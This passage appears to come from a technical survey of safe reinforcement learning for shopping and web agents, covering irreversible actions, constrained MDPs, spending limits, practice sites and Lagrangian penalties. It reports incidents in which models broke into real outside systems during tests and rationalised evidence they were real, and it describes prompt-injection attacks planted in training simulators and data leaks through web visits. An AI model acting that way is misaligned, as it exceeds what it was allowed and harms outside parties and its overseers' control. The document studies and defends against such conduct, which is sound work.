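| Change the account's password | Hard to recover | Changes to access always go in this class |
| Send her address to a new seller | Irreversible | The seller can keep it |

If she can cancel online, the subscription is in the same class as the order she wanted, so the agent can't rely on reversibility alone. It also has to consider what she asked for and how much a mistake would cost her.

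### Guessing the class from a web page

Ordinary websites don't label their buttons with these classes, so an agent has to guess. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent program that explores several paths through a site and goes back when one fails, so it needs to recognise steps it can't go back from. It distinguishes safe actions, which change only temporary things such as an open menu, from destructive ones, which change data on the server or in the browser's storage.

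Before each action, WebOperator quickly checks whether the action could be destructive. It treats scrolling and clicking links as safe. It flags button clicks unless the button's label suggests navigation, as "back", "search" and "refresh" do. It also flags pressing Enter, which often submits a form.

After the action, the program examines the requests that the browser sent. GET requests normally fetch data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change it. If the program finds a change, it rules out returning to earlier pages and continues from the current one.

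On WebArena, a set of practice sites, this second test confirmed only about 37% of the flagged actions. If an agent asked the user about every flag, it would ask roughly five unnecessary questions for every three useful ones. The 37% covers only flagged actions, so it doesn't measure how many changes the first test missed.

The signals can miss harmful actions and flag harmless ones, because the request types are conventions that a site's programmers can ignore. A site can cancel a booking in response to a GET request, and many sites use POST for harmless searches. A GET request can also disclose data, since anything the agent puts in a web address reaches the server. Putting detergent in the basket and paying for it may both send a POST request, although the user would care far more about the payment.

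The first test also depends on page design. It would flag a "Save 10%" button but pass the same offer presented as a link or tick box. The request check might then detect the subscription in time for WebOperator to reorganise its search, but only after the agent had bought it. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may fail on complex or unconventional pages. ClawBench avoids the problem by having a person find the committing request for each task in advance, which is more reliable but impractical for every site an agent might visit.

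### Writing harms as costs

Classes show where an agent should be careful, but training requires numbers. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and its standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Altman considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which optimises one and keeps the others within limits. Researchers were studying such problems before the book appeared.

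For a web agent, let $R(\tau)$ be the reward for trajectory $\tau$, let $C_k(\tau)$ be the total of cost $k$ over that trajectory, and let $d_k$ be its limit. The CMDP is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C_k(\tau)] \le d_k \ \text{ for } k = 1, \ldots, K.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, or the average over very many episodes. The designer wants the policy with the highest average reward among those that keep every average cost within its limit.

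Suppose a hasty policy completes 95% of orders and signs up for an unwanted subscription in 40 of every 1,000. A careful policy completes 88%, with one unwanted subscription per 1,000. If the limit is two per 1,000, the CMDP rules out the hasty policy and selects the careful one.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unwanted subscription. With a penalty of 1, the hasty policy scores $0.95 - 0.04 = 0.91$, higher than the careful policy's $0.88 - 0.001 = 0.879$. With a penalty of 5, the hasty policy scores 0.75 and the careful one scores 0.875. The designer would have to guess the right penalty, whereas a limit of two per 1,000 is easy to understand. Training can then search for a suitable penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier.

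A harm that either happens or doesn't becomes a yes-or-no cost. Let $C = 1$ if the episode ends with a subscription the user didn't ask for and $C = 0$ otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 1 \times P(\text{harm}) + 0 \times P(\text{no harm}) = P(\text{harm}),$$

so a limit of 0.002 is a permitted rate of two episodes per 1,000.

The average number of harmful events per episode is never lower than the probability that an episode contains at least one. If 2% of episodes each disclose three pieces of data and the rest disclose none, the average is 0.06, while the probability of any disclosure is 0.02. Limiting the average to 0.02 therefore also limits the probability to 0.02, but may be stricter than necessary.

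An agent's resource use is a matter of degree. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) counts one unit for each turn, each call to an outside program or each token the agent writes, depending on which resource has the budget. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) combines limits on web requests, accumulated delay and failures.

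If the cost is the total price, training may push the agent towards cheap goods that the user doesn't want. An alternative is the excess over her $60 limit, $\max(0, \text{total} - 60)$, which is zero for the $54.95 basket and $1.95 for the $61.95 one. But the excess is also zero when a dishonest shop raises a $45 order to $54, so the designer needs a second cost for the difference between the charge and the correct total.

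Discounting can also distort a cost. Many CMDPs multiply a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a $54.95 charge at step 40 would count as $36.76. That makes little sense for a shopping trip, where the payment comes near the end and the user owes all of it. Lamb and colleagues don't discount within an episode.

### Four forms of limit

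The CMDP limits an average, but a designer can also set stricter kinds of limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. Designers of web agents will mostly choose among the four below, where $b$ is the maximum cost allowed per episode and $\delta$ is the permitted share of breaches.

| Form | Condition | Suitable use |
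|---|---|---|
| On the average | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | Steps, calls, tokens and ordinary delay |
| On the probability of a breach | $P(C > b) \le \delta$ | Late orders and mistakes that are cheap to correct |
| On every episode | $P(C \le b) = 1$ | Payments |
| Ban on an action | The agent never takes it without approval | Disclosing data to a recipient the task doesn't need |

Average limits are popular partly because they have the same mathematical form as the reward, so standard training methods need little change. Stricter limits are harder to train for. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which concerns chat models, limits the expected harm because a limit on each response would require optimising against the worst possible one, which the paper considers brittle. Stricter limits also usually reduce the reward, as Wachi and colleagues note. For example, an agent that must never overspend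 will abandon some orders that would have turned out fine.

A limit on every episode becomes easier to apply if the agent keeps track of what remains. Suppose the user allows $60 across two shops. After a $35 purchase at one, the agent has $25 left, and it must refuse any larger order at the other. In general, if $b_t$ is the remaining budget and $c_t$ the cost of the next action,

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t, \qquad \text{and the agent may act only if } c_t \le b_t.$$

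This check can come too late if an action commits the user to future costs. Suppose the subscription has a minimum term of three months at $56.55 a month. The first payment fits within $60, but the full commitment is $169.65, and the agent cannot reduce it after signing up. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, therefore allow an action only if some policy could still keep the future cost within the remaining budget. They also show that when outcomes are partly random, the agent cannot update the budget just by subtracting each cost.

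For payments, a cap on every episode matches what the user means by "no more than $60". Training alone can't guarantee the cap, because a trained policy may still give a forbidden action a small probability. A payment card with a spending limit can enforce it, and so can a guardrail, which is a separate check that blocks the action. The designer should also limit the average overcharge, since many small overcharges could each stay under the cap.

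A ban suits data disclosure because nobody can reliably make up for a disclosure afterwards. A ban on all disclosure would make shopping impossible, so the designer has to list which data may go to whom. For example, a household agent may give the user's address to a shop that delivers detergent, but not to a pop-up that offers a prize.

An average limit is reasonable for steps and calls, because the company running the agent pays for thousands of episodes together, and a long episode does little harm if others are short. A hard cutoff is still useful for stopping an agent that gets stuck and keeps retrying the same click.

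### How an average can hide a breach

Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a limit of 10 steps and half have a limit of 40. The agent uses 18 steps on each task with the 10-step limit and 30 on each task with the 40-step limit.

| | Tight tasks | Generous tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Steps used | 18 | 30 | 24 |
| Steps over the limit | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The average of 24 satisfies the average limit of 25, yet the agent breaks the limit on every tight task. Lamb and colleagues describe this danger of pooling limits across tasks and set a separate one for each budget $b$:

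$$P(C > b \mid \text{the task's budget is } b) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the agent in the example fails because it exceeds the budget on every 10-step task. A pooled limit on the breach rate would be weaker. If only one task in 20 were a 10-step task, the overall rate would be exactly 5%, and the agent would pass. Even with separate limits, the agent can exceed the budget on a few hard 10-step tasks if it stays within it on the easier ones.

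Chat models have a similar problem, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half of its responses are unsafe. If the designer replaces negative costs with zero, the average rises to 2.5, which exceeds the limit.

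Peng and colleagues also observed this in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training that penalised each unsafe response led to fewer of them. These were text answers from small models, but the same arithmetic applies to web tasks. This is why the last row of the table counts only the steps over each limit, without subtracting steps saved elsewhere.

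Averages also hide how losses are distributed. An agent that loses €2 in every task has the same average loss as one that loses €2,000 in one task per thousand and nothing in the rest, so distinguishing them requires a limit on something other than the average.

| Limit | €2 in every task | €2,000 in one task per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of at most €2 | Kept | Kept |
| Loss above €100 in at most one task per 10,000 | Kept | Broken |
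| Any loss in at most 1% of tasks | Broken | Kept |
| Never more than €100 in one task | Kept | Broken |

A user who gives the agent one task a week for a year would lose €104 with the first agent. With the second, if losses are independent, she has about a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing at least €2,000. Many people would prefer the predictable loss. A limit on the probability of a breach works only if the designer chooses the threshold well, and it doesn't distinguish a €101 loss from a €2,000 one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) reflects the size of losses because it is the average loss in the worst share of episodes.

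A limit that covers the whole episode can also permit bad behaviour partway through. Suppose 95% of an agent's tasks lead to honest shops, where it never overpays, and 5% lead to dishonest ones, where it overpays by $10 on average. The overall average is $0.50, which satisfies a limit of $1. But once the agent has entered a dishonest shop, the user can expect to lose $10.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, would reject this policy if the same $1 limit applied in the dishonest shop, because they require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every sequence of events the agent might encounter. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) had already noted that average limits can make the only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any point the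 plan reaches. Limits on each individual path don't have this defect.

To meet the stronger requirement, an agent may need a record of how it reached a page. Suppose half of the users ask the agent only to compare prices, the other half ask it to buy, and both requests lead to the same checkout page. A policy based only on the current page can never press "Place order", because the user might have wanted only a comparison, but a policy that also uses the request can complete all the purchases. Gan and Mandal prove the general point with an abstract version of this case. Web agents usually do keep the request in view, which helps. However, the algorithm in the paper needs a finite set of states and known probabilities for what follows each action, which live websites don't provide.

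### Who sets the limits

The user is the natural person to set a spending cap, since it's her money. Lamb and colleagues train agents that receive their budget as part of the task, so a user could change it without retraining the model. The provider has to set other limits before anyone uses the agent, including how often it may sign users up for unwanted subscriptions, and the users affected might not agree that this rate is low.

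The provider gains when the agent completes more orders, while the user, a seller or a stranger may bear the harm from a looser limit. A user should be able to tighten any limit, but it is harder to justify letting her loosen one that protects somebody else. As a partial safeguard, Waghmare and Sufi let an organisation move an action to a less severe class if it records a reason, but they never allow this for a disclosure.

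Websites and toolmakers could supply the labels themselves, as some already do under the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which programs offer tools to AI models. Its optional hints can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints for 481 tools with their own draft labels and found different classes for 118. The hints have no category for compensable actions, and the protocol's documentation warns against trusting hints from untrusted sources. A dishonest shop could mark its subscription function as read-only.

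### Costs that nobody wrote down

A CMDP limits only the costs on the designer's list. If the list contains money, steps and unwanted subscriptions, nothing in training discourages an agent from joining a marketing scheme to get a discount, or from filling baskets at five shops and abandoning four of them. A tight limit can even make an unlisted harm more likely. For example, an agent with a small budget may choose a cheap seller with a poor record.

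A cautious agent can treat any unfamiliar action as irreversible by default. WebOperator does something similar when it flags every button without a reassuring label, and its 37% confirmation rate gives an idea of how many false alarms to expect. Consequences are harder to cover, because an agent can recognise an unfamiliar button but can't easily recognise that a familiar purchase will have an effect the designer never considered. Designers can add costs for such effects as they discover them, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

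### When the same action harms only some users

Some harms depend on facts that aren't on the page. A form that asks for a home address is harmless to most shoppers, but it may endanger a woman who is hiding from a violent former partner. The harm in the SEAM trials' spa booking also depends on such facts.

Mathematically, the harm assigned to an action can depend on the full state, which can include who the user is and what risks she faces. During training, the designer can build those facts into a practice site and record the harm even if the agent never looked for them. On the live web, the agent has to find those facts or ask about them.

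Earlier events in an episode can also change an action's class. Opening a web page is normally harmless, but after the agent has read private data, the address it opens could carry that data to a stranger. Once the agent has read private data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They replayed 29 recorded runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the responsible action. Their rule would have paused that action in all 29, whereas a rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have paused it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rule added only nine pauses to the 1,895 that the simpler one already required. The entire improvement came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. The replay doesn't show what users would have done when asked.

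Because users differ, a limit pooled across all of them can also hide harm to a small group. If one user in 200 is in hiding and the agent exposes every such user but nobody else, the overall rate of harmful disclosure is 0.5%, which satisfies a limit of 1%. A separate limit for users in danger would reveal the failure. But the provider would have to know who those users are to apply it, and someone in hiding has good reason not to tell a company that.

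## Where the agent can practise without doing damage

A provider may want no more than two of every 1,000 orders the household agent places to result in an unwanted subscription. To learn this limit by reinforcement, the agent first has to subscribe by mistake, so that the training program can record the mistake and make it less likely. On a real shop's website, each mistake would start a monthly charge.

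The limit in a CMDP applies to the finished policy, which can meet it after thousands of breaches in training. Suppose the rate of unwanted subscriptions falls steadily from 10% to the limit of 0.2% over 50,000 training episodes. The average rate is 5.1%, so the agent takes out about 2,550 unwanted subscriptions during training. Real runs can be longer. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety-training project at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, allowed up to 102,400 attempts (400 rounds of 32 tasks, with eight attempts at each task).

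Researchers have therefore looked for safer places to train, and each hides some of the harms.

| Place | Main cost | What it can teach | Harms it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted copy of a site | Building and checking each copy | Whole tasks, including purchases | Effects the builders left out, and harm to real people |
| Simulator written by a language model | Little, once the model has written it | When to use a tool, refuse, or ignore planted text | Misread pages and misleading buttons |
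| Recorded episodes | Collecting and filtering good attempts | Careful behaviour to imitate | The results of the agent's own mistakes |
| Live site with harmful actions blocked | Slow attempts, many of them lost to bot detection | Current pages with all their clutter | Whatever follows the blocked step |

### Copies of real sites

Researchers can reset a self-hosted copy of a website after every episode, which gives GRPO the repeated attempts from one starting point that it needs. Coding agents have made these copies cheap to build. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave a coding agent screenshots of real sites and had it write the pages, the database and a program to check the results. On average, each site cost $3.60 and took 83.5 minutes. The process failed for 39 of 136 sites, and in a small human review the checking program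 was right about task completion only 76% of the time. The program also leaves out payments, authentication and personal data, where many of the worst harms occur.

*WebHarbor* (2026) covers more of these dangerous steps but took more human labour. Of its 3,518 tasks, 448 involve a transaction or booking and 1,117 require the agent to log in. Its 57 contributors spent about five months on 153 copied sites. Volunteers reviewed each site two or three times, for one to two hours each time, so the reviews alone took roughly 300 to 900 hours. They were needed because 14 of the 26 sites in a pilot study had broken or shallow interactions.

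An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a defect of that kind. If the "Save 10%" button on a copied shop does nothing, pressing it has no consequences, and training won't discourage the habit. The contributors rebuild only the parts of a site that the chosen tasks need, along with some plausible wrong choices, because nobody could rebuild all of Amazon. They have probably left out the parts where unanticipated harms would occur.

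Builders can reproduce some of the live web's mess in practice sites. *WebForge* adds pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays to its generated sites, and *TimeWarp* (2026) provides several versions of the same site to imitate how the web changes.

A copy also has an advantage over any live shop, because its owner can inspect the whole database. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of web agents from Microsoft and compares the database before and after an episode. A language model then judges whether the agent made the intended change and no other. In the household order, an unwanted subscription would show up as an extra entry even if the agent never noticed it on the page. The same comparison could supply the cost for constrained training.

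### Simulators written by a language model

A simulator doesn't have to include web pages. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, a language model writes small Python programs that imitate the tools an agent can call, fills them with invented emails and files, and adds rules for scoring the task. It then plants an attack in a document or in the user's request. The training set has 15,222 tasks built from 323 tools. One machine held 10,000 of these environments in less than 2.5 gigabytes of memory, and the paper acknowledges trading realism for this efficiency.

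For tasks with planted instructions, the reward combines a task score $U$ with a safety score $S$, which comes from a separate model that judges the episode:

$$R = 0.5U + 0.25S + 0.25US.$$

If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that finishes the task safely earns 1. An agent that finishes it but obeys the attacker earns 0.5, while one that resists the attacker and finishes nothing earns 0.25. So an agent that can't yet both resist the attacker and finish the task earns more by finishing it unsafely. A limit on successful attacks would avoid fixing in advance how much safety counts relative to finishing the task.

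The project trained a small Qwen model and tested it on outside benchmarks. The results below are from AgentDyn, which includes shopping tasks.

| Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 12.1% |
| Imitating safe episodes | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning in simulators | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 22.8% | 3.1% |

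The combined training prevented about three quarters of the successful attacks, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, reinforcement learning alone cut successful attacks from 10.5% to 4.6% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. The safety gains therefore carried over to unfamiliar tests. Both benchmarks use tool calls, so neither tests whether the agent would notice a subscription box on a crowded checkout page.

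### Recorded episodes and guarded live sites

An agent can also learn without exploring, by imitating good attempts. Awadallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt tasks on live sites and copies of sites. They kept a recording of an attempt only if automatic checks found that the agent had done the task correctly, wasted few steps and consulted the user when it should have. They then trained their smaller models on these recordings. An earlier version of the system produced recordings on live sites for about $1 per task.

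Recordings are good for teaching an agent when to ask. The checks distinguish eight situations, according to whether the user has authorised the irreversible step, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal data. If the user has done all three, the agent should submit the form without pausing. But the filter discards episodes in which the agent continued without the approval it needed, so the smaller model gets little practice in recovering from that mistake. The smaller model also may not match the teacher it learns from. With 9 billion parameters, it completed 63.4% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 83.4% for the GPT-5.4 agent.

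Collecting episodes on live sites requires its own safeguards. The GPT-5.4 agent had instructions not to create accounts or post on forums. Whenever it asked the simulated user a question, another model checked whether an answer could lead to a purchase, a login, a message or a similar effect. If so, the system stopped and discarded the episode. This check covers only the agent's questions, so it would miss an agent that clicked "Place order" without asking. Blocking the network request that would complete the action, as ClawBench does, is a stronger safeguard.

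With either safeguard, the agent never sees the confirmation page or the charge that arrives a month later. Awadallah and colleagues built six copies of websites, including an email service and a marketplace, partly to fill this gap.

Live sites also make training erratic. In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. *Weblica* (2026) reports that timeouts and bot detection destabilised an earlier project that trained on live sites. If a site cuts the agent off halfway through a purchase, a reward based on completed orders counts the agent's careful steps as part of a failure.

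### Making rare hazards common

The designer of a practice site chooses how often a hazard appears, and the realistic rate is often too low for efficient training. GRPO provides no training signal about a hazard that no attempt in a group encounters. If each attempt has a 10% chance of encountering the hazard, 43% of groups of eight attempts will miss it entirely. Raising the chance to 40% reduces that share to less than 2%.

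However, adding hazards also changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose that an agent loses 0.1 points whenever it reads the subscription terms, and 0.5 points whenever it skips them and there is a hidden subscription. If 40% of episodes have one, skipping loses 0.2 points on average, so reading is better. If only 10% do, skipping loses 0.05 on average and is the better choice. If the designer's task has the 10% rate, training at an inflated 40% would therefore teach the agent to read the terms when skipping them earns more reward.

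To correct for this, the training program multiplies each episode's contribution by a weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{probability of this kind of episode in real use}}{\text{probability of this kind of episode in training}}.$$

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, use this correction in a method for avoiding rare but severe losses. They draw the hazard in 40% of training episodes for tests where it occurs in 10% of episodes at deployment. The weights are

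$$w_{\text{hazard}} = \frac{0.10}{0.40} = 0.25, \qquad w_{\text{safe}} = \frac{0.90}{0.60} = 1.5.$$

Of 1,000 training episodes, 400 contain the hazard and 600 are safe. Each hazardous episode has a weight of 0.25, so the 400 count as 100, and each safe episode has a weight of 1.5, so the 600 count as 900. Suppose the agent does harm in 320 of the 400 hazardous episodes. Its unweighted harm rate is 32%, but its weighted rate is $320 \times 0.25 / 1{,}000 = 8\%$, which is the rate the same agent would have in real use.

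Drawing 1,000 episodes at the real rate would also give about 8%, but less precisely, because only about 100 would contain the hazard. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate varies by chance, would be 0.86 percentage points instead of 0.37.

The weights are only as accurate as the assumed real rate. The designer of a benchmark can set that rate, but nobody knows how many live checkouts hide a subscription. If the true figure is 2%, the hazard's weight should be 0.05, so a weight of 0.25 is five times too high. Reweighting also can't help with a hazard that is missing from the practice site, because there are no episodes to weight.

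### Whether practice on copies carries over

Skills learned on copied sites transfer to live ones, though with some loss. In *NNetNav*, Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained the same small Llama model on recorded episodes from five copied sites, 15 live sites, or both.

| Training sites | Success on copies (WebArena) | Success on live sites (WebVoyager) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| Copies | 16.3% | 28.1% |
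| Live sites | 9.5% | 35.2% |
| Both | 14.9% | 34.1% |

Training on copies of websites produced about three quarters of the improvement that training on live sites did, although Murty and colleagues call the transfer from copies to live sites poor. The comparison favours live training because its episodes came from the same sites used in the live test. The gap was still large on some sites, such as Amazon, where the model trained on copies completed 24.4% of tasks and the one trained on live sites completed 43.9%.

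Chae and colleagues ran a stricter test by leaving the test sites out of training. On 220 live tasks, practice on copies of websites raised one small model's success rate from 13.2% to 20.5% and another's from 11.4% to 24.6%. But the first model's success rate on the hard tasks fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. *WebHarbor* reports that a small model trained by reinforcement learning on its copies competes with leading open-source agents on live benchmarks.

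The quality of a copy and its resemblance to the target both seem to matter. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared ordinary training on unchecked generated sites with a full method that includes checking the sites before training. The full method improved success by 14.2 and 16.5 percentage points on two outside benchmarks whose structure resembled the training sites, and by 6.2 points on tasks based on WebArena.

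All these results measure task completion. An agent could learn to find the checkout on any shopping site and still recognise subscription traps only when they look like those on the copies. The case for training the household agent on copies is therefore stronger for competence than for safety.

### Learning after deployment

Since the web keeps changing, a provider may want its agent to keep learning after release. The agent's first attempt at each task then counts, because it is made for a user. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a small student model and GPT-4o as its teacher. The student attempted a series of tasks once each. When it failed, the system could have the teacher try the same task. If the teacher succeeded, training made the student more likely to take the teacher's steps and less likely to repeat its own.

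Teacher calls cost money, and many are useless because the teacher fails too. The system therefore looks up similar past failures and estimates the teacher's chance of success as

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the teacher succeeded on past failure $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is larger for more similar tasks. Suppose three past failures have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the teacher succeeded only on the last. The estimate is $0.5/2.0 = 0.25$, below the threshold of 0.35 used in one test, so the system saves the call. If it has too little evidence about similar tasks, it calls the teacher anyway.

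The system also trains on only a few steps from each attempt. It keeps the teacher's steps that the student was least likely to take, and the student's own steps that it is most likely to repeat.

Together, these measures cut teacher calls by 22.6% and the student's training computation by 52.1% on average. Success stayed about the same with one training formula, but with another the number of tasks completed fell from 44.5 to 40.5 out of 125 on one test and from 50 to 46 out of 150 on the other. Without any teaching, the student completed 30 tasks on the first test and 14 on the second.

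This budget accounts for teaching but not for harm. Even the best student failed about two thirds of its first attempts, and the method treats an unfinished order the same as a wrong one. All the tests ran on simulated sites, where the teacher could safely start again. On a live shop, a student might order the wrong detergent and its teacher might then place a second order. A provider would need to confine such learning to steps that the user can undo, or have the teacher demonstrate on a copy of the site.

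### Keeping practice separate from the real web

A practice site protects people only if the agent can't leave it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. Some models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and one recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

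These were hacking exercises run without the usual safeguards, so they don't show how often a shopping agent would stray. They do show that telling a model it is in a simulation doesn't isolate it, and that if the statement is false, it may give the model a reason to act recklessly. A copy of a shopping site could pose a similar danger if one of its pages still linked to the real payment service.

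Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Chae and colleagues disable outside network access for their copies, which is a sensible default. A training team should also check before each run that outside connections fail, and supply only invented cards and accounts so that an agent that gets out can't spend a real person's money. An alarm on any outside connection would also help, because a later search of transcripts can miss an incident. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one from January that it found only in August.

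An agent that has to train on the live web cannot be isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. Training on live sites carries the same risk, so the program that blocks harmful actions must work even when the agent believes nothing it does is real.

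## Training with a penalty that adjusts itself

Once the training program can count the household agent's unwanted subscriptions on a practice site, it can use that count to train the agent to stay within a limit of two per 1,000 orders. The usual method penalizes the agent for each unwanted subscription, raising the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent stays within it.

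### From a limit to a price

A CMDP limits costs separately from the reward, but reinforcement learning raises a single number. The Lagrangian combines them by subtracting from the reward each multiplier times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \sum_{k} \lambda_k \left(\mathbb{E}[C_k] - d_k\right), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

To see why this respects the limits, suppose the designer picks the policy and an opponent then picks the multipliers to minimize $\mathcal{L}$. If some cost exceeds its limit, the opponent can make $\mathcal{L}$ arbitrarily low by raising that cost's multiplier. If every cost is within its limit, no bracket is positive, so the opponent minimizes $\mathcal{L}$ by setting the multipliers to zero, which leaves only the reward. The designer's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those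 that keep every limit, which is the solution to the CMDP.

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multipliers. While the multipliers stay fixed, the terms $\lambda_k d_k$ are constants, so improving the policy means raising the average of $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for each harm. With a multiplier of 2, a completed order scores $1 - 2 = -1$ if it includes an unwanted subscription and 1 if it causes no harm.

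### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Measure the reward and each cost separately.
3. Improve the policy, using the reward minus the priced costs.
4. Update each multiplier, with $\hat{C}_k$ for the measured average cost and $\eta$ for the step size:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{C}_k - d_k)\right).$$

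Suppose the limit on harm is 1% of episodes and the step size is 10. If the agent does harm in 5% of the episodes in a round, the multiplier rises by $10 \times (0.05 - 0.01) = 0.4$. If it does harm in only 0.5% of them, the multiplier falls by 0.05. The multiplier can't go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for doing harm.

The multiplier can rise faster than it falls. Measured harm can't be lower than zero, so the multiplier falls by at most 0.1 per round, and reversing the effect of a single round at 5% harm takes at least four rounds with no measured harm.

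Small batches make the measured harm rate noisy. If the true rate is 1%, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no harm. At the household agent's limit of 0.2%, that chance is 82%. The multiplier would then fall in most rounds and jump whenever a batch contained a subscription. Training programs therefore often update the multiplier from a moving average of the harm rate over several rounds.

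### Choosing a penalty in advance

A designer could skip the fourth step and fix the penalty before training. Suppose the agent can place an order directly or read the subscription terms first. A direct order earns 1, except that 2% of direct orders do harm and earn nothing. Checking first earns 0.95 on average, because it sometimes uses up the agent's steps, and it never does harm. If each harm costs a penalty $p$, acting directly earns

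$$0.98 \times 1 - 0.02 \times p,$$

so checking wins on average only once $p$ exceeds 1.5. If the reward counts the harmful order as complete, the threshold is 2.5. If harm follows only 1% of direct orders and they earn nothing, it is 4. The right penalty thus depends on a harm rate that the designer may not know and that changes as the agent learns.

In this example, an agent limited to doing harm in 1% of orders does best by checking half of them, which earns 0.965. No fixed penalty leads training to that policy. If the penalty is below 1.5, the best policy is never to check, which does harm in 2% of orders, and if it is above 1.5, the best policy is always to check, which earns only 0.95.

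*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) compared self-adjusting and fixed penalties on a small chat model that reads images, with a 10% limit on harmful answers. In one training run, the self-adjusting multiplier rose to 2.0 and then settled at 1.42. The trained model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of new adversarial prompts, compared with 12.2% without a limit. Fixing the penalty at 2 worked about as well, at 8.1%, but fixing it at 1.42 left the rate at 12.0%, so copying the final value from the successful run would have achieved almost nothing. The benefit of the self-adjusting penalty also varied between runs, with two further runs lowering the rate by 5.7 and 0.2 percentage points.

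### PPO-Lagrangian and Safe RLHF

Researchers developed this kind of training largely on simulated robots. PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei described in 2019, adds the multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which predates GRPO. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy and uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from a situation.

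In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian and six other safety methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian kept the average cost within the limit in 96% of the 24 settings, compared with 50% for subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed weight and 12% for ordinary PPO. But PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward of any safe method in only two settings. P3O, which raises its penalty while the robot breaks the limit, had the highest in eight, but it stayed within the limit in only 71%. Training with PPO-Lagrangian can keep an agent within its limit reliably but make it much less useful.

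*Safe RLHF* (2023) brought the same loop to chat models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. Safe RLHF trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on separate comparisons of harmlessness. Peng and colleagues describe a loop that alternates between improving the chat model with PPO and updating the multiplier.

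Safe RLHF also divides the combined signal by $1 + \lambda$, so a large multiplier $\lambda$ changes the balance between reward and cost without making the updates enormous. With a multiplier of 9, for example, the reward gets one tenth of the weight and the cost gets nine tenths. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this training shifted the answers of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, towards lower costs on provocative prompts. A learned model estimated those costs, so they are weaker evidence than human judgements would be.

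### Why GRPO needs a change

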